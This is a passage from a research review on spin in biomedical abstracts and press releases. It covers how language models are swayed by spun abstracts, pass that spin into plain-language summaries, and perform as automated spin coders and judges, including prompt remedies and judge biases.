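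*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether three newer models, Astra, Luna and Sonnet, overstate how much of a research question an existing paper answers. The researchers built questions by changing parts of published work. When a question differed from its source paper in several core parts, the models still rated that paper a near match 48% of the time, compared with 6% for other papers that differed as much. This task differs from summarizing, but here too the models overstated what a study covers.

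When the researchers afterwards asked the models to check the papers separately, the models rejected 31 of 34 such overstated claims. Peters and Chin-Yee asked for accuracy only before the model wrote its summary. Also asking it afterwards to compare the summary with the source might work better.

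## What models do with abstracts that already contain spin

Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source text, so a summary that repeated a spun abstract exactly would have passed their test. To study that case, Yun and colleagues gave 22 language models the 30 pairs of spun and neutral abstracts from the 2014 experiment with clinicians. The models had to detect the spin, judge the treatment and write a plain-language summary. Many could detect spin, but all of them rated treatments higher when the abstract contained it, and their summaries passed it on.

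Seven of the models were proprietary, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other 15 had downloadable weights, and seven of those were specialized for biomedical text. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Detecting spin

The detection prompt briefly explained spin, gave two examples and asked whether the abstract contained spin. The model could answer only yes or no. Half of the 60 abstracts contained spin, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right 50% of the time.

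The models' average accuracy was 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 97% (58 of 60 abstracts), followed by GPT-4o Mini at 85%. Seven models scored between 50% and 52%, and Yun and colleagues report that models near 50% gave the same answer for every abstract. The biomedical models averaged 63%, about the same as the general models with downloadable weights (64%) and worse than the proprietary ones (75%).

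These abstracts may be easier to classify than ordinary ones. The researchers who removed the spin in 2014 followed common guidelines, and in both neutral abstracts reprinted in the paper, the conclusion is that the treatment "was not more effective than" the alternative. A model could score well by detecting such a sentence, which many abstracts without spin don't contain.

### Judging the treatment

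In separate requests, the models answered the five questions that the clinicians had answered in 2014, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher the spun abstracts scored than the neutral ones.

| Question | Clinicians | Average of 22 models |
|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 0.71 | 3.38 |
| How rigorous is the study? | −0.59 | 0.28 |
| How important is the study? | −0.38 | 1.26 |
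| Would you like to read the full article? | 0.77 | 2.21 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 0.64 | 2.96 |

Spin raised the models' ratings of benefit almost five times as much as the clinicians'. The increase ranged from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B, two small biomedical models that sometimes failed to give a usable score. Yun and colleagues conclude that every model was more susceptible to spin than the clinicians. That is very likely true of most models, but the confidence interval for the clinicians' increase extends to 1.35 points, so BioMedGPT may have been no more susceptible than they were.

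The ratings of rigor also differ. Spin lowered the clinicians' ratings of a trial's methods but slightly raised the models' ratings.

One pair of abstracts describes a trial that tested whether an added procedure would help doctors find precancerous changes during colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The spun version stresses a significant increase in detection among women with mildly abnormal test results (14.4% against 11.4%) and concludes that it is "clinically meaningful". The neutral version gives the nonsignificant result for the two whole groups (21.8% against 19.9%) and concludes that the procedure did not help. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after the spun version and 3 after the neutral one.

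The two versions stress different facts, and a reader who knows only the favorable ones has some reason to give a higher score. Part of the 3.38 points is a response to selective reporting rather than to flattering language. But the clinicians read the same pairs, so this doesn't explain why the models' ratings rose so much more than theirs.

We also can't tell from the differences alone whether spin raised the models' scores or blunt neutral conclusions lowered them. The clinicians were skeptical of both versions. Their average ratings of benefit were 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without it, according to The ASCO Post. In the colposcopy example, GPT-4o Mini scored the neutral version close to the clinicians' average and the spun version far above it. If that is typical, the models rate neutral abstracts much as clinicians do but discount favorable wording far less.

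### Why detecting spin doesn't protect a model

The models that were best at detecting spin were affected by it about as much as the others. Among the six models with a detection accuracy above 80%, spin raised the rating of benefit by an average of 3.36 points, compared with 3.39 among the other 16.

The likely reason is that detecting spin requires a model to compare the conclusion with the results, while rating a treatment's benefit does not. The benefit prompt did not mention spin, and the model was told to give only a number. A model can produce a plausible number from the general tone of the abstract, and a conclusion such as "at least as effective" is a strong cue. It could have checked the conclusion against the confidence interval, but it was not told to, and it could not write out the comparison before answering. Each request was also separate, so a model that had classified an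 abstract as spun had no access to that answer when it rated the treatment.

Yun and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits one of their later results. When they used a single prompt to tell the model to look for spin and then rate the treatment, the effect of spin fell by two-thirds.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also found that misleading text can make models abandon many correct answers. Adding misleading context to medical questions lowered the average accuracy of 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. That test was deliberately adversarial, whereas a spun abstract may contain no false statement, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to the effect of spin. But both experiments show that testing a model's knowledge doesn't predict how it will respond to a misleading text.

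### Plain-language summaries

For the third task, the researchers asked models for help explaining the abstract to a fifth grader and capped the summaries at 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then had other models read the summaries and answer the same five questions, to check whether a reader who saw only the summary would still rate the treatment higher when the original abstract contained spin.

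The examples in the paper show how a summary can pass on spin without stating anything false. One trial tested a treatment for patients whose cancer had spread to the brain. OpenBioLLM 70B's summary of the spun abstract correctly reports that the treatment did not help patients live longer or stay independent longer, but it ends with the benefit, a lower risk of the tumors returning. Its summary of the neutral abstract mentions the same benefit but ends by saying that the treatment was no better than observation for most outcomes.

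Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B did worse with a trial in children with leukemia. Its summary of the spun abstract includes the claims that girls did better than boys on the treatment and that the treatment was good for survival, even though it also reports that survival was about the same in both treatment groups. Its summary of the neutral version contains neither claim and concludes that the treatment was no better than the regular medicine.

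Three models served as judges. The next table shows how much each judge's rating of benefit rose because of spin in the original abstract, both when the judge read the abstracts and when it read the summaries by all 22 models.

| Judge | Reading the abstracts | Reading the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

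The judges never saw the original abstracts but still gave higher ratings when those abstracts were spun, so the summaries clearly passed on the spin. Amplification would mean that the summaries misled readers more than the abstracts did. The two figures are almost identical for each judge, so there is no sign that the summaries amplified the spin on average or that simplifying the text removed any of it.

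This comparison can't show whether the summaries amplify spin, though. A summary might drop a flattering subgroup result and also drop the p-value that would have made a reader cautious, and the two changes could cancel out. The judges are also very sensitive to spin. To measure amplification properly, researchers would need people to rate both the abstracts and the summaries, or coders to mark each claim in both. Yun and colleagues also leave the question open.

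All three judges read the same summaries, so the differences between their ratings come from the judges. Spin in the source raised OpenBioLLM's ratings by almost two points more than Claude's, and each judge's ratings rose by close to the same amount as when it read the abstracts themselves. Which model wrote the summary made little difference. A figure such as 3.59 therefore depends as much on GPT-4o Mini as on the summaries. On some questions, spin in the source moved Claude's and GPT-4o Mini's ratings in opposite directions. It raised one judge's ratings by 1.35 points for rigor and 2.73 for importance, and lowered the other's by 0.18 and 0.34.

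An evaluation with only one judge would not have shown any of this. Some newer benchmarks check how much their scores depend on the judge. *MedConclusion* (2026), which tests how well models write the conclusions of biomedical abstracts, does so by using a second judge.

These summaries were faithful to the source's claims but not to the evidence. Much of this problem comes from the abstracts, since a model given only an abstract can't report an unfavorable result that the abstract leaves out.

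### Three remedies

Yun and colleagues tried three prompts meant to make the models more cautious when judging the treatment. All three described spin and advised the model to be more skeptical of abstracts that contained it. In the first, the researchers correctly told the model whether the abstract contained spin. In the second, they inserted the model's own earlier answer to that question, whether or not it was right. In the third, they asked the model to detect spin and rate the treatment in a single response. The table gives the effect of spin on the rating of benefit for all 22 models and for seven of them.

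| Model | Detection accuracy | No remedy | True labels | Own labels | Detect, then judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 | 67% | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 85% | 3.57 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83% | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 68% | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57% | 2.93 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
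| Mistral 7B | 50% | 3.90 | 2.60 | 2.87 | 1.40 |
| BioMedGPT 7B | 50% | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The prompt that combined detection and judgment worked best, bringing the average close to the clinicians' 0.71, even though the model had to detect spin itself. It is also the most practical remedy because it doesn't need true labels, which exist only for abstracts that someone has already coded.

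Accurate detection can't be the main reason for the improvement. Llama 2 13B was only slightly better than chance at detecting spin, yet the combined prompt almost eliminated the effect. Mistral 7B gave every abstract the same label, so its labels contained no information, but inserting them still reduced the effect by about a quarter. The advice to be skeptical probably accounted for much of the improvement by lowering scores in general. In the colposcopy example, the combined prompt lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating of the spun version from 7 to 4 and its rating of the neutral version from 3 to 2. When all the scores move toward zero, the gap between them shrinks even if the model is no better at telling good evidence from bad. A prompt that urged skepticism about every abstract, without mentioning labels or asking the model to detect spin, would show how much of the improvement comes from the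 advice alone.

A small gap is therefore not enough to show that a model evaluates trials well. BioMedGPT's gap of zero probably means that it gave almost every abstract the same score. AlpaCare overcorrected, rating treatments 1.29 points lower when the abstract contained spin. A better test would include trials of treatments that worked, to check that a cautious model still rates those treatments highly.

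### Results for 150 more abstracts

A later version of the paper added 150 abstracts of trials in orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. Other researchers had already coded them as containing spin. No one had written neutral versions of these abstracts, so GPT-4o did, using the instructions from the 2014 experiment. The team corrected formatting differences between the two versions of each abstract but did not change the content.

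| Measure | 30 original pairs | 150 further pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection accuracy | 67% | 60% |
| Best detection accuracy | 97% | 77% |
| Effect of spin on judged benefit | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| With true labels | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| With the model's own labels | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Effect in summaries, judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.47 | 0.80 |
| Effect in summaries, judged by GPT-4o Mini | 3.59 | 1.69 |
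| Effect in summaries, judged by OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.32 | 1.70 |

Spin still raised the ratings on average, so the original finding isn't limited to cancer trials. The smaller effect is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute it to the use of GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. If GPT-4o left some of the spin in, the two versions would be more alike and some abstracts labeled neutral would still contain spin, which would explain both the smaller effect and the lower accuracy.

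GPT-4o also appears to have been given only the abstract. The human rewriters had restored missing results, such as the death rates in the breast cancer trial, which a model given only the abstract can't do without inventing them. The further pairs may therefore differ mainly in wording, and if so, 1.99 is closer to the effect of wording alone. The trials in these pairs also came from other fields and may have contained milder spin.

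The models' own labels did not reduce spin's effect on the rating of benefit here, while true labels still cut it by almost half. The models' accuracy averaged 60%, so they were too often wrong about which abstracts needed skepticism. Asking for detection and judgment together helped, but less than it had with the original pairs. These results are the better guide to everyday use, where nobody has prepared matched abstracts, and they make the remedies look less dependable.

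### Old models, public abstracts and no lay readers

The main results come from 30 pairs, so one model's accuracy of 67% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The averages over 22 models are less noisy, but averaging doesn't correct for the narrow selection of trials.

The pairs have also been public since 2014, and the models may have seen them or the original abstracts in training. Recognizing a trial probably has a limited effect on their answers. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether 250 published cancer trials had met their primary outcome. Given only an article's identification number, the models were right 63% to 67% of the time, a little better than the 58% they would have reached by always answering yes. When the abstract was altered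 to report the opposite of the true result, 96% to 99% of their answers followed the altered text. The 2014 pairs also omit the titles and mask the names of the treatments compared, which makes the trials harder to recognize.

Newer models might do better with spin, since in the same study they were right 96% to 97% of the time when they had the real title and abstract. But that prompt asked a factual question about the primary outcome, and the older models had trouble when asked for a general judgment. Newer models may also do better because they often reason at length before they answer, which resembles the combined prompt that worked best. Nobody appears to have published results for the 30 pairs with models released in 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

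The summaries were written for people without medical training, but none of them read the summaries. Models are a doubtful substitute. Peters and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 a survey about 18 scientific conclusions that laypeople and scientists had also taken, and the models, laypeople and scientists interpreted the conclusions differently. The closest evidence from human readers is in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin in health news*, where spin raised patients' and caregivers' ratings of benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Those increases are larger than the clinicians' and smaller than any judge's in the original test. Lay readers of the summaries might also fall between the clinicians and the judges, but the trials used news stories, which differ from summaries for a fifth grader.

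### Systems that read only abstracts

Many articles are behind paywalls or under copyright restrictions, so a system that answers questions about research often has only the abstract. Some systems use abstracts by design. In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) describe a newsletter for doctors in which a model summarizes the abstracts of new trials from five leading journals.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) examined whether abstracts make stronger claims than the articles they introduce. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B read the full text of articles from eight journals published by MDPI. It identified each article's main result, then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. It produced all three ratings for 14,149 articles.

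In six of the eight journals, covering fields such as healthcare, chemistry and electronics, the claim was weakest in the discussion and strongest in either the abstract or the conclusions. In the humanities and social science journals, it was about equally strong in all three sections. The claim was probably weaker in the discussion because authors usually explain the limits of their work there and have little space to do so elsewhere. A model without access to the discussion may omit these limits and state the finding too confidently.

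Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, reasoning that the study was about how models read. That is reasonable, but the results therefore don't show that the authors overstated anything. The model was also given the whole article when it rated each section, so it could identify the discussion and may have rated it lower partly because discussions are usually cautious. A more direct test would give a model only the abstract in one request and the full article in another, then compare how confidently it reports the finding.

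Human coders found a similar pattern in Khan and colleagues' study of cardiovascular trials, where spin was more common in conclusions than in discussions.

A model can also misclassify a trial's result when it is given only part of the abstract. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* that OpenAI's o1 misclassified ten of 104 unsuccessful cancer trials as successful when given only the abstract's conclusions, but classified the same ten correctly when given the title and full abstract. Six of those ten conclusions did not mention the primary outcome. An abstract that omits the primary outcome could mislead a model in the same way, and correcting the mistake would require the full article or the trial's registration.

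Giving a model the full text does not fully solve the problem, because main texts contain spin too. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reports spin in 33% of abstracts and 40% of main texts. The full text does include the results and stated limitations, but the experiments with paired abstracts suggest that a model may not use them unless the prompt asks it to check the claims.

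## Whether language models can do the coding

Researchers would like to automate coding because coding by hand is slow. Even at five minutes per summary, one coder would need about 400 hours for Peters and Chin-Yee's 4,900 summaries, and a second coder would double that. Developers release new models every few months, so hand-coded results often describe models that many people have stopped using. A language model could code all 4,900 summaries within hours, but its codes are useful only if researchers know how often they are wrong.

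### The first tools

Koroleva and Paroubek (2017), in *On the contribution of specific entity detection and comparative construction*, presented early work on detecting spin automatically. In *Annotating Spin in Biomedical Scientific Publications*, they report that experts often disagree about what counts as spin. For example, when an abstract doesn't define the primary outcome, some experts consider this definite spin and others a less serious gap in reporting. Koroleva and Paroubek therefore decided to ask annotators simpler questions, such as whether two phrases refer to the same outcome.

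This work led to a prototype, which *DeSpin* (Koroleva, Kamath and colleagues, 2020) describes as the first tool for detecting spin. The prototype searches abstracts of randomized trials for three warning signs: a missing or downplayed primary outcome, a claim that two treatments are similar when the trial wasn't designed to show this, and a comparison of one group of patients only with itself. To find a missing primary outcome, the software extracts the outcome that the researchers named in advance and the outcomes reported in the abstract, then checks for a match. A person then decides whether the abstract contains spin.

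Koroleva and colleagues tested each step of their software separately. It found 90% of the primary outcomes and 78% of the reported outcomes, and it recognized 91% of the matching pairs. If the errors are independent, all three steps succeed about 64% of the time. The researchers did not test whether the software's final warnings agreed with experts' judgments of spin.

Matching outcomes takes medical knowledge. The annotator counted "glycaemic control" as a match for HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, but did not count "systolic BP" as a match for blood pressure, because systolic pressure is only part of blood pressure. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested four small language models on this task without training them for it. The best combination reached an F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that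 are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. Older models trained on such pairs had scored 0.87 to 0.90, but on a version of the data that still contained duplicates.

The small models were also sensitive to the wording of the rules. When Ajdovec and colleagues told them to reject partial matches, the share of true matches that Llama 3 8B found fell from 58% to 33%. Larger models would probably do better, but researchers who revise a prompt need to measure its errors again.

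### Detecting exaggeration in press releases

In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) used the codes from the Cardiff studies to test software. They assembled 663 pairs of sentences, with one sentence giving the main finding from a paper's abstract and the other giving it from the press release. According to the Cardiff coders, the press release exaggerated the causal claim in 144 pairs, downplayed it in 113 and matched it in 406.

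They tried two approaches with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. In one, the model read both sentences and judged directly whether the press release exaggerated. In the other, it rated the causal strength of each sentence on the four-level scale that Yu and colleagues used, and the software compared the two ratings. The best F1 score, averaged over the three categories, was 0.47 for direct judgment and 0.61 for separate ratings. Software that always answered "matched" would score about 0.25. Part of the advantage of separate ratings comes from the test itself, because the Cardiff coders had also rated each text separately.

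The classifier did best when both sentences were correlational or when a press release exaggerated a correlational finding. It did worst with direct causal claims, especially when one sentence was direct and the other conditional, as in "gardening improves sleep" and "gardening may improve sleep". This is a serious weakness, because readers distinguish direct causal claims from weaker ones more reliably than they distinguish the weaker ones from each other. Software that misses this change could give a press office or a language model a good score even when readers get a much stronger message than the paper's.

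Wright and Augenstein advise caution in using such classifiers and expect them to do worse on texts that simplify the science more. That warning applies to chatbot summaries, which people often request because they want something simpler.

### A test on psychiatric abstracts

More recent models can attempt the whole judgment from a written definition. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its types. The model first classified 60 reference abstracts, four times each. It flagged abstracts with spin 100% of the time (sensitivity) and left those without spin unflagged 91% of the time (specificity), so all ten of its errors were false alarms.

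Perlis then gave the model 663 abstracts of trials and meta-analyses from three leading psychiatric journals, and it flagged 296 of them (44.6%). Some of those were probably false alarms too. There is a standard correction for this, which, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, goes back to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

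For the psychiatric abstracts, this gives (0.446 − 0.09) / 0.91, or about 39%. To check the result, suppose that 259 of the 663 abstracts contain spin. The model would flag all 259 and 9% of the other 404, or about 36 more. That makes 295, almost exactly the number it actually flagged.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the two error rates, which were measured on unusually easy abstracts. The 60 reference abstracts are the 30 pairs of spun and neutral abstracts from *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. Ordinary abstracts include many borderline cases, and the models that Yun and colleagues tested were worse at detecting spin in their 150 additional pairs than in these 30.

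The reference abstracts also differ from the ones Perlis wanted to classify. They all describe cancer trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes. The psychiatric sample was not limited to unsuccessful trials and included 134 abstracts of meta-analyses, which can contain other kinds of spin. The model flagged spin somewhat more often in meta-analyses than in trials (49% against 43%), but nobody had measured how often it wrongly flagged meta-analyses, so spin may not actually be more common in them.

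The published confidence interval for specificity, 86% to 95%, is probably too narrow as well. It treats the 120 classifications of neutral abstracts as independent, but they came from only 30 abstracts. If the model nearly always classified the same abstract the same way, the interval should be closer to 77% to 97%.

The table shows how the corrected share of psychiatric abstracts with spin changes with the error rates. Only the first row uses the rates Perlis measured.

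| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share with spin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | 39% |
| 100% | 80% | 31% |
| 100% | 70% | 21% |
| 80% | 91% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 41% |

The 296 flags could thus mean that a fifth of the abstracts contain spin or that half do. Perlis acknowledges that false alarms may have led the model to overestimate spin, but the model may also have missed subtle cases that the reference abstracts didn't include.

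*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction whenever a model does the grading, with error rates estimated from texts that people have labeled. But the correction is unreliable when the model codes poorly, because the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, the denominator is 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the corrected share by ten points.

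### Comparing a conclusion with its abstract

Koechli and colleagues avoided having to define spin by asking a factual question, whether a trial had met its primary outcome. They used 250 cancer trials, each with two groups and one primary outcome. Two people answered independently, agreed on 243 trials (97%) and easily settled the rest. OpenAI's o1 then answered the same question from the abstract's conclusions alone and, in a separate request, from the title and full abstract. If the model wrongly classifies a trial as successful from the conclusions alone but gets it right from the full abstract, the conclusions may be misleading.

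This happened with ten trials. Besides the six conclusions that left out the primary outcome, one mentioned an improvement in that outcome that occurred only in a subgroup, and another mixed primary and secondary outcomes without saying which were which. Most coders would call these patterns spin or at least unclear writing.

The remaining two were false alarms. One was for a trial in children with leukemia. Its conclusions correctly stated that patients lived longer after total body irradiation plus a drug, which was the standard treatment. The trial was testing an alternative. The model was given only the conclusions, which didn't show which treatment was new, and it apparently treated the better one as new. The same thing happened with a trial of two drugs for breast cancer that had spread to the bones. In both cases, the conclusions reported a bad result for the new treatment, which is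 the opposite of spin.

Both false alarms came from noninferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is not much worse than the standard one. Coders who use the 2010 scheme normally exclude such trials, and doing so here would have removed both errors. Another simple fix would be to tell the model which treatment was being tested.

The method also misses some spin. Koechli and colleagues checked ten randomly chosen trials that the model had correctly classified as unsuccessful, and the conclusion of one reported the primary outcome only for a subgroup that had benefited. Authors can also admit that a trial failed and still recommend the treatment. The model would then answer the factual question correctly, but the method would miss the unsupported recommendation.

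Still, researchers could adapt this approach to chatbot summaries. They could have one model summarize trials whose results are known, then ask another model, or preferably a person, to judge from the summary alone whether each trial met its primary outcome. If readers often get this wrong, the summary is misleading, whatever its wording. This would test whether summaries match the evidence, and determining the correct answers would require much less judgment than coding spin. It would work only for studies with a clear primary outcome, and it would not measure overgeneralization or exaggerated advice.

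### Scoring claims against a paper's own results

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a more general system for measuring overstatement. They extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers and collected the relevant text, tables and figures from each paper. Eight language models then rated each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). Like the frameworks for clinical trials, this method tests claims against the study's own results, but it doesn't depend on a trial's primary outcome.

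In one demonstration, the researchers paired the same evidence from a paper with different claims. The claim that the authors "formally prove" a result scored 0.85, because the paper contained only experiments. The claim that their observations "suggest" a more limited result scored 0.1.

To bring the ratings closer to experts' judgments, James and colleagues had the same models rate the claims again after reading comments from the papers' peer reviewers. This raised the scores by only 0.028 on average, with about half rising and a third falling. The comments made the models agree with one another somewhat more, but such a small change is weak evidence that the scores match what reviewers think. The reviewers had also commented on whole papers rather than rating each claim for overstatement.

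The more direct check compared the automatic scores with those of two raters with PhD-level expertise, who each scored 30 claims. Agreement was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can give partial credit for near misses. This is encouraging for a subjective judgment, but 30 claims are too few to show whether the models make particular kinds of errors. For example, a model might recognize "formally prove" as too strong but miss a claim that extends a result from one dataset to all datasets.

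James and colleagues also found that leaving out any one of the eight models changed the scores very little, so no single model dominates the result. But all eight could still make the same mistake, and averaging would not remove it.

### Judges that share the writers' biases

Shared mistakes matter most when one language model codes another's summaries. A model that tends to turn "was associated with" into "reduces" when it summarizes a study may also accept that change when it checks another model's summary. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in tests with known answers, model judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers.

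A judge may also favor its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% CI 1.18 to 1.26). But *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found no overall self-preference when four models judged summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Only one of the four judges had also written summaries, so this was a limited test.

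Zarei and colleagues did find other strong biases. When the judges chose between two summaries, they preferred the longer one 74% of the time. This fell to 57% after the researchers made the summaries about equally long. Swapping the order of these summaries made the judges reverse their choice in 24% to 53% of cases, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. These inconsistencies fell by 44% to 65% when the researchers both let the judges call a tie and prompted them to reflect before choosing.

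A coder who reads one summary at a time can't be biased by the order of the summaries, but length could still affect the codes. A longer summary has more room for both caveats and overstated claims.

Research is mixed on whether model judges prefer text written by models in general. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that nine small models rarely chose a human-written summary over one of similar length by a model, even a much weaker model. But *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found that five more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ranked human summaries above those by each model 70% to 95% of the time. Human raters did so 66% to 90% of the time. The second study excluded each judge's scores for its own summaries and asked for separate ratings of qualities such as faithfulness and coherence, while the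 first asked only which summary was best. Better models and more specific questions may both have contributed to the difference in results.

Using judges from several companies may not make the coding much more reliable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), automatic judges agreed with one another more than with human labels and made many of the same confident errors. If five models all code a summary as free of spin, that may be only slightly better evidence than one model's coding.

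Most of these experiments concern preferences or the quality of answers, so they don't show how large the biases would be for a narrow question such as whether a sentence makes a direct causal claim. But they still show that agreement among models can't replace a comparison with human coders.

### What a human-coded sample must establish

Before researchers rely on a model to code a category, they need to know that human coders agree on it. Tier and colleagues' coders reached a kappa of only 0.35 on whether an abstract presented a nonsignificant result as effective. If two careful people often disagree, a model can match one and contradict the other, so its error rate has no clear meaning. Researchers should therefore report human agreement and the model's errors separately for each code, because a model may spot generics reliably but not inflated advice.

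The sample must also come from the texts that the researchers want to code. None of the spin detectors described here was tested on summaries written by language models. These summaries may contain different errors from those in abstracts and press releases, and they are often more fluent and uniform. The human coders shouldn't know which model wrote a summary or how the model doing the coding classified it.

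To compare models, researchers need to measure the coder's errors on each model's summaries separately. Suppose that 30% of the summaries by each of two models, A and B, contain spin. The coder has a specificity of 90% for both, but it detects 90% of the spin in A's summaries and only 60% in B's, perhaps because B's style resembles its own. It therefore flags 34% of A's summaries and 25% of B's. If the researchers apply the correction with the average sensitivity of 75%, they get 37% for A and 23% for B. The correction increases the difference between the models from 9 to 14 percentage points, even though their true rates are equal.

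*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* states that such shared corrections assume the judge errs equally often on every model. This assumption can fail even within one study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction carefully. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar, and the researchers measured its sensitivity (87%) and specificity (97%) on 164 pairs that people had labeled. Their confidence intervals included the uncertainty in both rates, but they still had to assume that the rates held for all 65,704 pairs.

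Measuring sensitivity takes a lot of human coding when spin is rare. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 60 summaries that contain a given kind of spin. If that kind appears in one summary in ten, people would have to code about 600 randomly chosen summaries for each model under test.

Researchers can often save money by having people code a sample of the summaries that the model flagged and a sample of those it didn't. Suppose the model flags 40% of a chatbot's summaries, and people find spin in 85 of 100 flagged summaries and 5 of 100 unflagged ones. The estimated rate of spin is then 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 37%. Because people coded that chatbot's own summaries, researchers don't have to assume that the model's error rates on other texts still apply.

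Evaluators would need to repeat the check whenever they changed the coder's prompt or model. They should also keep some of the human-coded summaries private, so that later models aren't trained on the answers.

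## Whether a spin score measures honesty

A spin score counts the places where a text goes further than its source or the evidence allows, so it measures how misleading the text is. Honesty usually also depends on what the writer believed, which none of the frameworks records. An evaluator needs further evidence before calling a model with a high score dishonest.

### The frameworks compared

The table sets the frameworks side by side and adds whether anyone has shown that the faults they count mislead readers.

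| Framework | What it counts | Baseline | Agreement | Evidence that it misleads readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 classification for trials | Stress on other results, or claims of benefit or equivalence, after a nonsignificant primary outcome | Evidence | Kappa 0.62 to 0.77 by section, 0.35 for one central item | Yes: clinicians rated benefit 0.71 points higher out of 10 |
| 2016 classification for reviews | 21 kinds of spin in abstracts | Evidence | Kappa 0.70, or 0.94 after coders met | None known |
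| Cardiff codes for press releases | Stronger advice, causal claims or claims about people | Source's claims | Kappa 0.88 overall | Partial: readers notice "causes" and "can cause" but not the finer steps |
| Four-level scale for headlines | Causal wording | Evidence, since all the correlations were spurious | Kappa 0.80 to 0.84 | Partial, as for the Cardiff codes |
| Codes of Peters and Chin-Yee | Generics, present tense and advice | Source's claims | Kappa 0.79 to 0.95 | Mixed for tense |
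| Expert review by Haber and colleagues | Causal language too strong for the study's methods | Evidence | 47% raw agreement on the strength of a paper's language | None known |
| Overstatement scores of James and colleagues | Claims stronger than the paper's own results | Evidence | Alpha 0.62 between automatic scores and two raters | None known |

These agreement figures allow only a rough comparison of the frameworks, partly because kappa depends on how common a category is. Coders tend to agree most about features they can see in the grammar, such as a causal verb or the present tense, and least about whether a conclusion fits the evidence. The evidence of effects on readers is strongest for the 2010 classification, which demands the most judgment. An evaluator who chooses a framework for its high kappa may therefore get a precise count of something that hardly affects readers.

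### Deception and error

People can deceive without saying anything false. A seller deceives a buyer by saying that a roof has never leaked without mentioning that the builders finished it last week. The 2002 breast cancer abstract similarly reported a long response among the patients who responded but left out the deaths. If misleading by emphasis is a form of deception, a spin score tests a part of honesty that a check for false statements would miss.

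The trial definition also requires no motive, and for a patient who relies on a summary, the motive makes no difference to the harm.

But the seller deceived the buyer only because the seller knew the roof was new. Someone who believed it was twenty years old would have said the same words by mistake. Similarly, a student who thinks a p-value of .43 proves two drugs equal may write the same sentence that an author would use to hide a failed trial. The student isn't deceiving anyone, but the definition of spin ignores motive, so both get the same score.

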